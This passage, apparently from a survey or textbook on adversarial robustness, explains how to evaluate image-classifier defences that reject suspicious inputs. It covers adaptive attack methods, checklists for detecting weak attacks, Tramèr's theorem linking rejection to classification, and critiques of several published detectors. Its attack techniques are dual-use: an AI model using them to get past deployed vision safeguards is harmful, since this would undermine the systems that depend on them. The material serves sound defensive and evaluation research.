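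Adding steps and restarts to an attack should eventually stop lowering a defence's accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues observe that restarts alone can often lower it by ten points or more. For Yin's defence, going from 100 to 200 steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. This was part of their evidence that the remaining accuracies of 11% and 37% were close to the defence's true robustness. They also point out that the defence was simple, with no obvious reason for gradients to fail, and that their attack was simple too. They admit that this argument is empirical. The original attack might also have stopped improving after enough steps, because extra steps can't make up for a loss function that rewards the wrong thing.

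The best white-box attack should do at least as well as any black-box or transfer attack, as the section on attacker knowledge explains. If it does worse, a stronger white-box attack probably exists. One defence that encodes pixel values as strings of ones and zeros had a reported accuracy of 80% under a white-box attack, but images transferred from another model cut it to 67%. A failed transfer attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, as Tramèr and colleagues note. For a pipeline that openly rejects inputs, the decision-based attacks described earlier are a better comparison, because they can test directly whether the system accepts the image with the wrong label.

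Random sampling can mislead when the classifier is random. Tramèr and colleagues tried random changes with many restarts on a complicated generative classifier, and after a few thousand trials its accuracy on digits had fallen below 50%. They then found that the classifier's scores varied greatly from run to run. Many of the "successes" came from repeating the query until the classifier made a mistake. A tester should therefore also resubmit the clean image the same number of times.

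Passing all five checks doesn't prove that an attack is good. *Obfuscated Gradients* warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. They argue that it isn't sufficient, particularly for defences that inject noise into the network.

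### Testing the parts, and testing the attack

If an attack on the full pipeline fails, the tester should attack each part alone. One attack tries only to change the label, and another tries only to lower the rejection score of an image that already has a wrong label. If the first fails, the protection may come from the classifier itself. Tramèr and colleagues removed the masking and reconstruction from ME-Net and still couldn't get the classifier below 10% accuracy. Training on masked images had made it somewhat robust, which explained why their attack on the full defence had stalled at 15% accuracy. If both separate attacks succeed easily but the joint one fails, either the two goals conflict within the budget or the joint objective is poor. The remedies in the previous section help to tell which.

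Some failures are visible in the record of the attack's run. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) proposed six indicators that detect such failures automatically. One detects attacks that found an adversarial example partway through but returned a later image that wasn't one. This mistake is easy to make with a rejection stage, because a search that alternates between the classifier and the detector may fool both at one step but only one of them at a later step. The attack should test the image against the full pipeline after every step and save any that succeeds.

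Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test whether an attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. They modify the network slightly so that every image has an adversarial example within the budget, then run the same attack. If the attack misses these examples, its failure on the unmodified network is poor evidence of robustness. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the attack from the original evaluation failed this test, while the stronger attacks that later broke those defences passed it.

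When a system can reject inputs, a planted example is useful only if the system also accepts it. A tester could pick a random point within the budget that the detector accepts, then retrain only the classifier's last layer so that this point gets a wrong label and the points around the original keep the right one. Retraining doesn't affect the detector's scores if it uses earlier layers, but if it uses the logits, the scores change and the tester has to reset the threshold and confirm that the system still accepts the planted point. Passing the test shows that the attack can find some examples of this kind, though those in the real system may be harder to find.

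### The checks applied to a published claim

*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) describes a detector for residual networks. In these networks, each block of layers adds a correction to the image's internal representation. The detector measures the size and direction of each correction and passes the measurements to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on whether the image is adversarial. Karkar and colleagues also train some networks with a penalty that keeps the corrections small, which is meant to make attacked images easier to detect.

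In most of the tests, the attacker doesn't know about the detector. The tests also include two adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, both of which start with images that fool the network but not the detector.

The first adaptive attack, HopSkipJump, treats the network and detector as one system with an extra "detected" label. It got 16.5% of the images past the detector on an ordinary network and 6.8% on a network trained with the penalty. The second attack looks for a set of measurements that the forest accepts, then searches for an image that produces them and still fools the network. It succeeded on 14% of images against the network trained with the penalty. Since the detector originally caught nearly every successful attack, Karkar and colleagues conclude that detection falls "to 85% at worst".

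The 85% applies only to the network trained with the penalty. On the ordinary network, the detector had caught 98.6% of successful attacks of the kind used as the starting point, so losing 16.5% of those leaves about 82%. The checks raise more serious doubts:

| Check | Published result |
|---|---|
| Success reaches 100% with no limit on the change | No limit stated for either attack; highest success 16.5% |
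| Success grows with the budget | No results by budget |
| More steps and restarts don't help | One setting: 50 iterations and up to 10,000 evaluations |
| White-box beats black-box | Holds on the network with the penalty (14% against 6.8%); no comparison on the ordinary one |
| Each part attacked alone | Network: yes. Forest: attacked, but no success rate given |
| Attack finds planted examples | Not tested |

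The first row matters most. HopSkipJump starts from an image that already gets the desired answer and follows the decision boundary towards the original. Here it should have started from a clean photograph of the wrong class that the detector accepts, and it would then have succeeded every time at *some* distance from the original. Karkar and colleagues instead describe starting it from the image the detector had just rejected. The low success rate may therefore mostly show that the attack rarely found a valid starting point. The useful result would be how close to the original the attack could get, which they don't report.

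The second attack picks measurements that the forest accepts, but perhaps no image near the original can produce them. Its objective also keeps rewarding a higher loss on the true label after the predicted label has changed, which can divert effort from evading the detector. Karkar and colleagues acknowledge that a better loss, or an attack designed for random forests, would probably improve it. As they point out, the main difficulty is that a forest's output changes only in jumps and has no useful gradient.

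The remedies from earlier in this section apply here. The measurements themselves are differentiable, so an attacker could train a small neural network to imitate the forest and use its gradients, as Bryniarski and colleagues did for steganalysis. The attacker could also copy the measurements of a clean image from the target class, which is equivalent to logit matching. Testers should run either attack with a stated budget, several weights and many restarts, and check the results against the original forest.

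Karkar and colleagues also didn't attack their best detector, which combines a general forest with one for each predicted class. They expect it to be harder to evade, and it may be, but the attacker can again combine the conditions by taking the higher score, and He and colleagues found that such combinations can add little. This doesn't show that the detector is weak. The 85% is an upper limit on its detection rate under these conditions, and the attacks used were too weak to show how far below that the true rate is.

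### Who should run the attack

Designers know their defence best and have the code, but they also want attacks on it to fail. Requiring them to attempt an adaptive attack has greatly changed practice. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet all thirteen defences they studied were weaker than claimed. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

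Outsiders have more reason than designers to keep trying to break a defence, and they need only one working attack. *Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and broke six completely and one partly. It couldn't weaken the claims for the other two, which both relied on training with attacked images. An outsider's failure to break a defence is better evidence of robustness than a designer's, provided that the outsider made a serious attempt and describes it. But most defences never get this attention, and outsiders who rebuild a system from its description may attack something slightly different. They can send their adversarial images to the designers to help check that the attack works on the original system. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences, and every group except one, which didn't reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

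Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They observed that most adaptive attacks reuse the same building blocks, such as loss functions, search methods and ways to replace a layer that hinders the attack, and wrote a program that searches through combinations of them. On 24 defences, the program found clearly stronger attacks than AutoAttack for ten, and attacks that were about as strong or stronger for the rest. Such a search can help a tester avoid a poor choice of loss or step size, but it can't find the flaw in Roth's detector unless the building blocks include logit matching.

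AI agents can read a defence's paper and code and write a new attack, so they aren't restricted to a fixed list of attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability. One agent broke 75% of a set of simplified defences written as exercises, but only 13% of real defences with their original research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones, though only 54% of the exercises. Agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so these figures probably understate what an agent could do today.

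Anyone can easily verify an agent's successful attack by measuring the change to the image and running the altered image through the pipeline. An agent's failure is as hard to interpret as a person's. Before a designer cites that failure as evidence of robustness, the agent should have run the same checks, including the planted examples, and the designer should publish the agent's code and a record of what it tried.

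## What robust rejection would imply for robust classification

Attacking a defence properly takes a lot of work, and a failed attack may prove little. A theorem by Tramèr provides a much quicker check using only the designers' published figures. It shows that a classifier that withstands attacks by rejecting them can, in principle, be turned into one that answers every input and withstands attacks half as large. If nobody has come close to building the second kind of classifier, the claim about the first is hard to believe.

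### Turning a rejecting system into a classifier

Let $f$ be a system that can reject inputs, with a robust accuracy with rejection of 70% at distance $\epsilon$. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier $g$ that never rejects. Given an input $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have altered, $g$ does the following:

1. Run $f$ on $\hat{x}$. If $f$ accepts it, return $f$'s label.
2. If $f$ rejects it, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $f$ accepts, and return the label of that one.
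3. If there is no such input, guess.

The theorem states that $g$ has robust accuracy of at least 70% at distance $\epsilon/2$ and clean accuracy at least as high as $f$'s.

To prove it, take a clean image $x$ with true label $y$ on which $f$ is robust. This means that $f$ labels $x$ correctly and accepts nothing within $\epsilon$ of $x$ under a wrong label. The attacker moves $x$ to some $\hat{x}$ at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If $f$ accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is right, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $f$ rejects $\hat{x}$, the search can't come up empty, since $x$ itself is within reach and $f$ accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ instead, but by the triangle inequality

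$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so $f$ gives $x'$ the right label too. Hence $g$ answers correctly wherever $f$ was robust. With a budget of 8 pixel levels for $f$, the attacker on $g$ gets 4 levels and the search uses the other 4.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped digits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can also *correct* a single flip by choosing the nearest valid message, so 010 is read as 000. In general, a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many. In this analogy, clean images correspond to valid messages, and rejecting an input corresponds to detecting an error.

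$g$ is precisely defined, but nobody can run it in practice because it has to search for an input that $f$ accepts. For a CIFAR-10 image, changing each pixel value by up to 4 levels either way gives about $10^{2931}$ candidates, and no known method reliably finds an accepted one if $f$ is a neural network.

The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image. A patch's size is the number of pixels in the block it covers. If one 5 × 5 patch is in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image and another is in the bottom right, each covers 25 pixels, but a single square patch covering both would need all 1,024.

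Known limits that hold for every classifier, regardless of running time, also apply to rejecting systems. For some tasks, researchers have proved that no classifier with a given clean accuracy can exceed a certain robust accuracy at distance $\epsilon$. It follows that no rejecting system with the same clean accuracy can exceed that robust accuracy at distance $2\epsilon$. (The paper prints $\epsilon/2$ here, but the theorem gives $2\epsilon$.) Results showing only that a robust classifier is hard to compute don't apply to rejecting systems, because $g$ is also hard to compute.

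### Turning a classifier into a rejecting system

The converse construction turns a classifier $g$ that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a system $f$ that is robust with rejection at $\epsilon$. The system $f$ runs $g$ on the input, then searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the input for any point that $g$ labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one.

Suppose $g$ gives the right label $y$ to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of a clean image $x$. Then $f$ accepts $x$. If an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ to $\hat{x}$, the point halfway between them is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so $g$ labels it $y$. If $g$ gives $\hat{x}$ a wrong label, that label differs from the halfway point's, so $f$ rejects $\hat{x}$. Tramèr states this result for any distance, but it requires a halfway point. The usual norms provide one, but it may not exist if pixel values must be whole numbers and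 the budget is odd.

This direction lowers clean accuracy. The new system accepts a clean image only if $g$ gives one label to everything within $\epsilon/2$, so its clean accuracy equals $g$'s robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$. The best classifiers for CIFAR-10 get about 94% of clean images right and 74% under attack at 8/255. Converted into a rejecting system for 16/255, such a classifier would get only 74% of clean images right. The original classifier labels about another 20% of all clean images correctly, but the new system would reject them.

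*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024) made this second construction practical by replacing the exhaustive search with PGD. The system rejects an input if PGD finds another input with a different label within a set *rejection radius*. The table shows robust accuracies. The networks in the first column were trained on attacks of 8/255, and those in the last two columns on attacks of 4/255.

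| Dataset and network | Always answers, attacked at 8/255 | Always answers, attacked at 4/255 | Can reject, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 47.8% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 42.9% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 18.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% |

The last two columns agree almost exactly, as the theory predicts for a perfect search. But a PGD search comes without a guarantee, and an attacker can look for images around which it fails. The attack by Palumbo and colleagues therefore maximises

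$$L(h(z), y) + \lambda'\,\|z - p(z)\|$$

where $h$ is the network, $z$ the altered image, and $p(z)$ the point within the rejection radius where the top two classes are closest to a tie. If $z$ is near a boundary, $p(z)$ is near $z$. If $z$ is deep inside the wrong class, $p(z)$ lies at the edge of the search region, and the system accepts $z$. On one CIFAR-10 network with this rejection rule, robust accuracy was 59.2% under AutoAttack and 45.8% under the new attack.

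### Checking published claims

To apply the theorem, a reader converts the results claimed for a detector into robust accuracy with rejection, halves the budget, and compares that accuracy with the best known classifier's at the new budget, for the same dataset and norm. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, using the sum of error rates from the section on counting attacks where necessary. For twelve of them, the claimed results implied a classifier better than the best one known, mostly by a wide margin.

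The CIFAR-10 detector of Raghuram and colleagues is a good example because its designers had tried an adaptive attack. Their error rates, added up earlier, imply a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 56% for attacks up to an $L_2$ distance of 4. By the theorem, a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at distance 2 must then exist, but the best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance. Either the designers had made a huge but unreported advance in robust classification, or their attack was too weak.

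The claim for the same detector on MNIST looks even worse. It allowed an $L_2$ distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker can often swap one digit for another.

The table gives this and some of the other claims, with the best classifier results Tramèr used in 2022.

| Detector | Dataset | Claimed distance | Claimed robust accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the distance |
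|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Yin | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Tramèr likens the check to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's rule of thumb that a proof is suspect if its approach seems to yield a much stronger result that its authors never discuss. The theorem concerns *all* attacks within the budget, but most of these designers had tested only against fixed attacks, and catching five particular attacks implies nothing about classifiers.

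A claim that passes the check may still be false. Roth's detector was one of the two that passed, but logit matching later reduced its detection rate to 0%.

### Baselines for 2026

Classifiers have improved since 2022, so the comparison needs current figures. *RobustBench*, maintained by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the standard ranking. It uses AutoAttack and accepts results from stronger attacks. The table lists the top classifier in each category, and the last column gives the distance at which a rejection claim can use that classifier as a baseline.

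| Dataset and norm | Attack on the classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Compare with rejection claims at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 16/255 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 8/255 |

The ranking has changed little recently. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust models in the first category, none published after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same CIFAR-10 model in first place. Bunzel names a different leader, MeanSparse, with 75.28%, but Croce and colleagues report 73.10% for that model. The lower figure may come from a stronger attack. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower figure is the better baseline.

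Most rejection papers on CIFAR-10 use a budget of 8/255, so they need a baseline at 4/255, which the ranking doesn't include. The top model's robust accuracy at 4/255 must lie between 73.71%, its robust accuracy at 8/255, and 93.68%, its clean accuracy, because a smaller budget can't make an attack more successful and robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. A reader who needs a precise figure can download the model and run AutoAttack on it at 4/255. A detector with a claimed robust accuracy of 95% at 8/255 fails the check without that step, because it implies a classifier that is more accurate under attack than the top model is on clean images.

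### Could a slow classifier be much more robust?

One objection is that $g$ is extremely slow, while the classifiers in the ranking are fast. Perhaps a classifier with unlimited computing time could reach 56% where fast ones reach 10%. The ranking excludes models that, like $g$, run an optimisation loop on each input, so it can't be used to test this.

Tramèr replies that robust classification seems to be limited by data, not computation. Constructing $g$ requires no training data beyond what $f$ used. Other researchers have proved that, for a simple artificial task, robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the *training* images, so more computation wouldn't obviously help. The construction also allows $g$ unlimited time only when it classifies an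 input, which is presumably less useful than unlimited time for training.

For certain contrived tasks, a robust classifier has to be slow. Tramèr argues that natural images can't be such a task, because people easily recognise slightly altered photographs, but he doesn't claim to have proved this.

The ranking partly supports this. Three of its CIFAR-10 entries come from a single 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues. With extra training images, moving to a much larger network raised robust accuracy from 62.76% to 65.87%. Adding the extra images to the larger network's training raised its accuracy more, from 57.14% to 65.87%. So more computation helps, but by a few points, and most of the detectors that failed the check would need a gain of 20 points or more.

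A newer result shows that computing after the input arrives can help in principle. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task on which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input withstands attackers who can beat every fixed model with the same training budget. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, and each input in the task can have many valid answers, unlike in classification. The attacker may also send any input, not just a slightly altered one. For image classifiers, the paper cites a 2022 study in which none of the tested defences that do extra computation on each input improved on fixed models.

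Given this objection, a failed check is, on balance, a strong reason to doubt the claim but does not refute it. A designer who believes the claim can say that it implies a breakthrough in classification, so that readers can examine it with that in mind.

### Certified rejection

Some defences come with a mathematical proof, called a certificate, that no change within the budget can succeed. A stronger attack can't overturn such a result, so certified figures are a more reliable measure of how much rejection helps.

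*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) describes interval bound propagation, a simple way to obtain a proof. The method replaces each pixel value with the range the attacker could reach and computes the resulting range at every layer. If one input lies between 1 and 3 and another between 0 and 2, a unit that computes twice the first minus the second must lie between 0 and 6. At the last layer, if the upper bound on the wrong class's score minus the right class's score is below zero for every wrong class, no allowed change can alter the answer. The bounds get looser with each layer, so the method often fails to certify robust images.

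With a rejection class, the proof has to establish a weaker condition. For each wrong class, it is enough that either the right class or the rejection class scores higher at every point within the budget. The classifier must still label the clean image correctly.

In Tramèr's comparison for CIFAR-10, a rejecting system by Sheikholeslami and colleagues had a certified robust accuracy of 37% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, while a classifier by Zhang and colleagues that can't reject had 39% at 4/255. With both budgets doubled, the rejecting system had 32% at 16/255 and the classifier had 33% at 8/255. Rejection therefore roughly doubled the distance that could be certified, as the theorem and its converse would suggest.

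Tramèr warns that this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Given unlimited time, one can certify any robust classifier by trying every allowed change, so it would not be surprising if a slow certified classifier did much better. Later in 2022, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues extended the approach to several rejection classes in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*. Adding classes alone didn't work well, so they added a training penalty that encourages the network to use all of them.

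A certificate covers one model, one norm and one distance, so it doesn't cover a rotated image or a sticker. It also shows only that the answer is stable. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model that is confidently wrong about an image stays confidently wrong throughout the certified region. Certified accuracy therefore counts only test images that the model also labels correctly. For a rejecting system, the 37% includes images on which an attacker can force a rejection, so it doesn't guarantee that the system will give an answer.

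Methods also differ in what they cost and how certain they are. Brau and colleagues explain that exact verification of ordinary networks is too slow for large models. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. Their own subject is networks with a known *Lipschitz constant* $L$, a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. For the $L_2$ norm, the answer can't change within a distance of

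$$\frac{\text{top score} - \text{second score}}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

With $L = 1$ and scores of 5 and 4, that is about 0.71, and computing it takes one run of the network. Standard attention layers have no such limit, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

The converse construction takes little computation with these networks, because the system can compare the margin between the top two scores with a threshold instead of searching. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists a 2022 network, AOL, with 71.6% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 49.0% certified accuracy at an $L_2$ distance of 108/255, or about 0.42. If a system built on AOL rejected every image that it couldn't certify at that distance, its certified robust accuracy with rejection would be 49.0% at twice the distance, or about 0.85. But it would also reject some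 clean images that AOL labels correctly, and these make up more than 22% of all clean images.

*LipNeXt*'s own networks, which never reject an input, beat earlier ones on nearly every measure, but AOL's 49.0% was still higher at that distance. Robust accuracy looks much higher when it is measured with attacks than when it is proved. At an $L_2$ distance of 0.5, the top classifier in the ranking still has 84.97% accuracy under attack.

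### Retraining after the test inputs arrive

In all the systems so far, the designers fix the model before the attacker chooses inputs. A *transductive* defence instead trains on a batch of test inputs, which may include attacked ones, before answering. The attacker can't compute gradients through the final model because it doesn't exist when the attack is made.

Palumbo and colleagues combined this with rejection. For each batch, their system trains a network on attacked versions of the labelled training images and the unlabelled test inputs. For the test inputs, it trains the network to predict the same label for nearby inputs as for the original. The system then rejects any input whose predicted label PGD can change within a quarter of the perturbation budget.

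Their theory explains why combining retraining with rejection might work. If clean images of different classes are far enough apart for retraining alone to withstand attacks of size $\epsilon$, retraining with rejection could withstand attacks of up to $3\epsilon$. But the guarantee depends on finding a network that meets certain conditions on the attacked batch, and under the weaker assumptions the method may be unable to identify one.

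To attack such a system, the attacker has to predict how it will train. Palumbo and colleagues adapted an attack called GMSA, which repeats these steps ten times:

1. Train a copy of the defence on the training data and the current version of the test batch.
2. Alter the test images to fool the copies trained so far, either on average or in the worst case, using the objective given earlier that also seeks acceptance.
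3. Where the copies suggest that the system would misclassify or reject the clean image anyway, leave that image unaltered, since rejecting a clean image counts as an error.

The attacker knows the method but not the random numbers the defender will use in training. The table shows a small network's robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| GMSA with the ordinary loss | 85.3% |
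| PGD on the attacker's own copy, seeking acceptance | 78.1% |
| AutoAttack on the attacker's own copy | 75.6% |
| GMSA seeking acceptance | 73.9% |

Palumbo and colleagues conclude that both the repeated training and the new objective are essential. The objective clearly matters, but the full attack beat plain AutoAttack by only 1.7 points. That could mean the defence's measured robustness is close to its true robustness, or that the attack could still be improved. The same kind of attack had cut two earlier transductive defences to 39.6% and 5.5%. Further attempts take a lot of computation because every round requires training a network.

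A larger network reached 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100. Palumbo and colleagues compare the CIFAR-10 figure with 71.1% for the best classifier they list, which must answer every input. Their system rejected 11.1% of the inputs, so it gave the right answer on at least 70.5%. Much of its lead therefore comes from not counting rejections of altered images as errors, though it used a smaller network than the 71.1% classifier.

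Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply to this system. The proof requires a fixed $f$ that gives consistent answers on $x$, $\hat{x}$ and $x'$, but this system's answer for an image depends on the whole batch. Even for a fixed system, the CIFAR-10 result wouldn't look implausible, since it would imply 81.6% robust accuracy at 4/255, close to the 79% in Tramèr's table.

The practical obstacle is training time. Training takes up to twice as long as ordinary adversarial training, and the system has to repeat it for every batch. Palumbo and colleagues recommend batches about as large as the training set, for uses that don't need quick answers. That might suit an archive that labels 50,000 photographs overnight, but not a car that has to recognize each road sign immediately.

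## How recent rejection defences were tested, and what the tests support

Designers of early detectors mostly trained them on images from a fixed set of attacks. In 2024, Lapid and colleagues trained detector networks this way, using images from ordinary PGD, and the networks separated PGD images from clean ones perfectly. But when attacks also targeted the detector, the area under the ROC curve fell to zero for most of the networks, meaning that those networks nearly always rated attacked images as *less* suspicious than clean ones.

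Since about 2019, more designers have trained the rejection stage on attacks that try to get past it. This makes the tests harder to interpret, because when an attack fails, the training may have worked, or the tester may have used only the kind of attack used in training.

### CCAT: low confidence on altered images

In CCAT, the training method of Stutz and colleagues, the network learns to be less sure of an attacked image the further it lies from the original. If $r$ is the size of the change, the target for training is

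$$\lambda\cdot\text{true label} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{uniform}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1-\frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^{10}$$

where "uniform" gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the target for the true class is 41% at a tenth of the budget and barely above 10% at half the budget. This steep drop is probably why CCAT rejects so many slightly altered digits.

The adaptive attack uses PGD to maximize the highest probability assigned to any wrong class. It keeps a step only if that probability rises, and otherwise reduces the step size. Stutz and colleagues needed up to 1,000 steps against CCAT, while 200 were enough against ordinary adversarial training.

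CCAT was trained only on $L_\infty$ attacks, in the hope that its low confidence on attacked images would carry over to other norms. On CIFAR-10 with an $L_2$ budget of 2, its measured error rate was 52.2%, compared with 98.4% for a network trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. CCAT's true rate must be higher, because $L_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 0.03 already reached 68.4%, and the $L_2$ budget includes every change those attacks could make. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.03 moves an image an $L_2$ distance of only 1.66. The $L_2$ attacks must therefore have missed many images that the $L_\infty$ attacks had broken. The same happened with the house numbers, where the error rates were 29.0% for $L_2$ and 39.1% for $L_\infty$. CCAT may still resist $L_2$ attacks better than ordinary adversarial training does, but by less than the measured $L_2$ error rates suggest.

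### Rectified confidence

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes an alternative to confidence as the score for rejecting inputs, because a network can be confident and wrong. Suppose a network assigns a photograph of a dog a probability of 80% for "cat" and 15% for "dog". Its confidence is 0.80, but its *true confidence*, the probability of the correct label, is 0.15. The correct label isn't available in deployment, so the system has to estimate the true confidence. Pang and colleagues add a small extra network whose output $A$ lies between 0 and 1, and train it so that confidence times $A$ matches the true confidence. The ideal $A$ in this example is 0.15/0.80, or about 0.19. When the network's answer is right, the ideal $A$ is 1. The system rejects an input if the product, called the *rectified confidence*, is too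 low.

They prove that if $A$ is within $\xi/2$ of its ideal value and the confidence is above $1/(2-\xi)$, the rectified confidence is above one half for every right answer and below one half for every wrong one. With an error of at most 0.1 in $A$, for example, the confidence has to exceed 56%. But an attacker will look for images that break the first condition by making $A$ badly wrong, and the theorem doesn't limit how many of those exist.

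Pang and colleagues attacked the classifier and the score at the same time, using five objectives. They tried several weights for each objective, with 500 steps and ten restarts. In another test, they looked for the smallest change that fooled both. On CIFAR-10, fooling the classifier alone took an $L_2$ distance of 0.87, and fooling both took 3.28. The second figure overstates what an attacker needs in practice, because the attack had to reach a score above the median for the training images. A system that rejects 5% of clean images accepts much lower scores.

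The new score, rectified confidence, also did only slightly better than confidence alone. With adversarial training and under ordinary PGD at 8/255, accuracy on the accepted inputs was 58.2% with rectified confidence and 57.3% with confidence alone.

### CPR, and one test for several defences

CPR, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, rejects an image if a short PGD search finds a different label nearby. On CIFAR-10, the search takes ten steps within a radius of 0.0055, about 1.4 pixel levels. Chen and colleagues chose that radius so that the system would reject about 5% of the clean images it labels correctly. To attack CPR, they tried to produce images that get the same wrong label before and after the search, and they used BPDA because the search has no simple gradient.

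They also wrote adaptive attacks for the earlier defences, so their results allow a direct comparison. The table shows robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10. The 16/255 budget is larger than the one used in training.

| Training and rejection stage | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| CCAT | 27.7% | 8.8% |
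| Rectified confidence | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES, CPR | 57.1% | 21.9% |

With 1,000 test images, a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance, so rectified confidence did about as well as a plain confidence threshold at 8/255. CCAT did much worse. CPR's lead of about seven points is probably real under these attacks, but CPR's own designers built them. Palumbo and colleagues later attacked a similar neighbour check with a different objective and reduced robust accuracy on one network to 45.8%, so CPR's figures may also be too high.

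### A detector trained against its attacker

Lapid and colleagues tried to repair the detectors that had failed. Their method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains the detector for another 20 rounds on images made by orthogonal gradient descent to fool both networks. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 5% and a perturbation budget of 16/255, this training reduced the average success rate of such attacks across six detectors from 84% to 1%.

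That result fails the check based on Tramèr's theorem by a wide margin. One of the classifiers labels 94.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. If its detector rejects 5% of clean images and no attack succeeds, robust accuracy with rejection is at least 89% at 16/255. The theorem then implies that a classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 8/255 exists, but the best in the RobustBench ranking has 73.71%.

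The test results also suggest that the attack was failing. Its success rate generally fell as the budget grew. It reached 17% at some smaller budgets but never exceeded 6% for any detector at 16/255. Any change allowed under a smaller budget is also allowed under a larger one, so the attack at 16/255 must have failed on some images where it could have succeeded.

One likely cause is the listed step size of 0.03, which is nearly half the budget and allows only coarse adjustments. Another is that the printed formula for the orthogonal step has the projection the wrong way round, as described earlier, though the code may differ. The attacker's loss stopped improving after a few steps, which Lapid and colleagues took as a sign of robustness, but the same thing would happen if the search were stuck.

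The experiments show that a detector can learn to catch the kind of attack it trains on. They also included selective gradient descent, which wasn't used in training but is similar to the training attack. A convincing test would use smaller steps, several weights and a decision-based attack.

### A separate verifier trained on joint attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far published a more informative test with their verifier in November 2026. Their system rejects an image when the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's answer, with a separate threshold for each predicted class. They set the thresholds on 15% of the training images. If fewer than 20 of those images fall into a class, the system uses a single threshold based on the full 15%.

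To train the verifier, they pick a wrong class $r$ for each image and search within 8/255 for an altered image $u$ that minimises

$$L(f(u), r) - L(g(u), y) + 0.05\,G(u, r)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $g$ the verifier, $y$ the true label and $L$ the usual training loss. The first term makes the classifier answer $r$. The second makes the verifier lose the true label. The last is a form of camouflage, since $G$ is small when the image's activations look like those of a clean image of class $r$. The verifier then learns to give the altered image its true label.

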